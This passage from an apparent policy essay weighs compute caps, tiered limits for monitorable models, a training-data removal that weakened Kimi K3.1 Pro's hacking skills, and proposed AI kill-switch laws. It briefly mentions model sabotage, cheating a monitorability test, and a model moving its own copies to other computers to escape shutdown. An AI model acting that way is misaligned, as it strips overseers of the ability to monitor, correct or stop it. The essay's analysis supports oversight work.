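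The effect also depends on which computation the law counts. A cap on initial training alone would favor smaller models that reason for longer when they answer, which OpenAI found easier to monitor. A cap that also covered reinforcement learning and everyday use would count long written reasoning against the limit. Lawmakers have good reason to count all of it, because developers could otherwise get around the cap, but a broader count puts more pressure on developers to shorten the reasoning.

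A government could offset that pressure by giving monitorable models a higher limit. It might allow 10^27 operations for a model that passed a monitorability test and 10^26 for one that did not. A developer would then gain more from keeping its model monitorable than from saving some computation. The test would have to be hard to cheat, because passing it would raise a company's limit tenfold.

### Misuse of a model that people can monitor

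Readable reasoning helps the people who run a model. If a criminal asks a company's chatbot to help break into a hospital, the company's monitors may notice the plan and block the account. But if the criminal runs a downloaded copy, nobody else sees the reasoning. The same is true if the company or government that controls the model misuses it. A perfectly readable and obedient model could help an official plan a coup. Design rules that improve monitoring therefore help most against accidents, sabotage by the model, and misuse by customers of a hosted service.

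For other kinds of misuse, a developer can try to limit a particular ability. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model scored 33%, so removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

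Moonshot changed how it trained the model in order to weaken one ability, which was both a design choice and a modest capability limit. The result shows how hard it is to separate a dangerous skill from useful ones, because a model that understands software well can work out many attacks without having read about them. Moonshot later released the weights, so other people can train the missing knowledge back in, usually for a small fraction of the original training cost. Any limit on hacking ability also affects defenders, who use the same skill to find and fix flaws.

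A stricter limit on hacking ability might require developers to weaken their models' general programming skills, which would harm legitimate users far more. Keeping the most capable models on company servers would preserve those skills and let monitors watch for misuse, but it would take away the independence that draws many users to open-weight models.

### Building in the ability to stop

Some proposals use a design rule to make a cap enforceable. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. California's December package of AI bills also calls for emergency shutdown plans,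 according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

An emergency power of this kind would restrict useful models less than a permanent cap, because they could operate until there was evidence of danger. Monitorability would make the power more useful, because a model's written reasoning might give officials the grounds they need to act early. Someone would still have to notice the danger in time, and the power wouldn't stop copies that a thief, or the model itself, had already moved to other computers. If regulators think a model could escape before they could act, they would have to stop the developer from training it.
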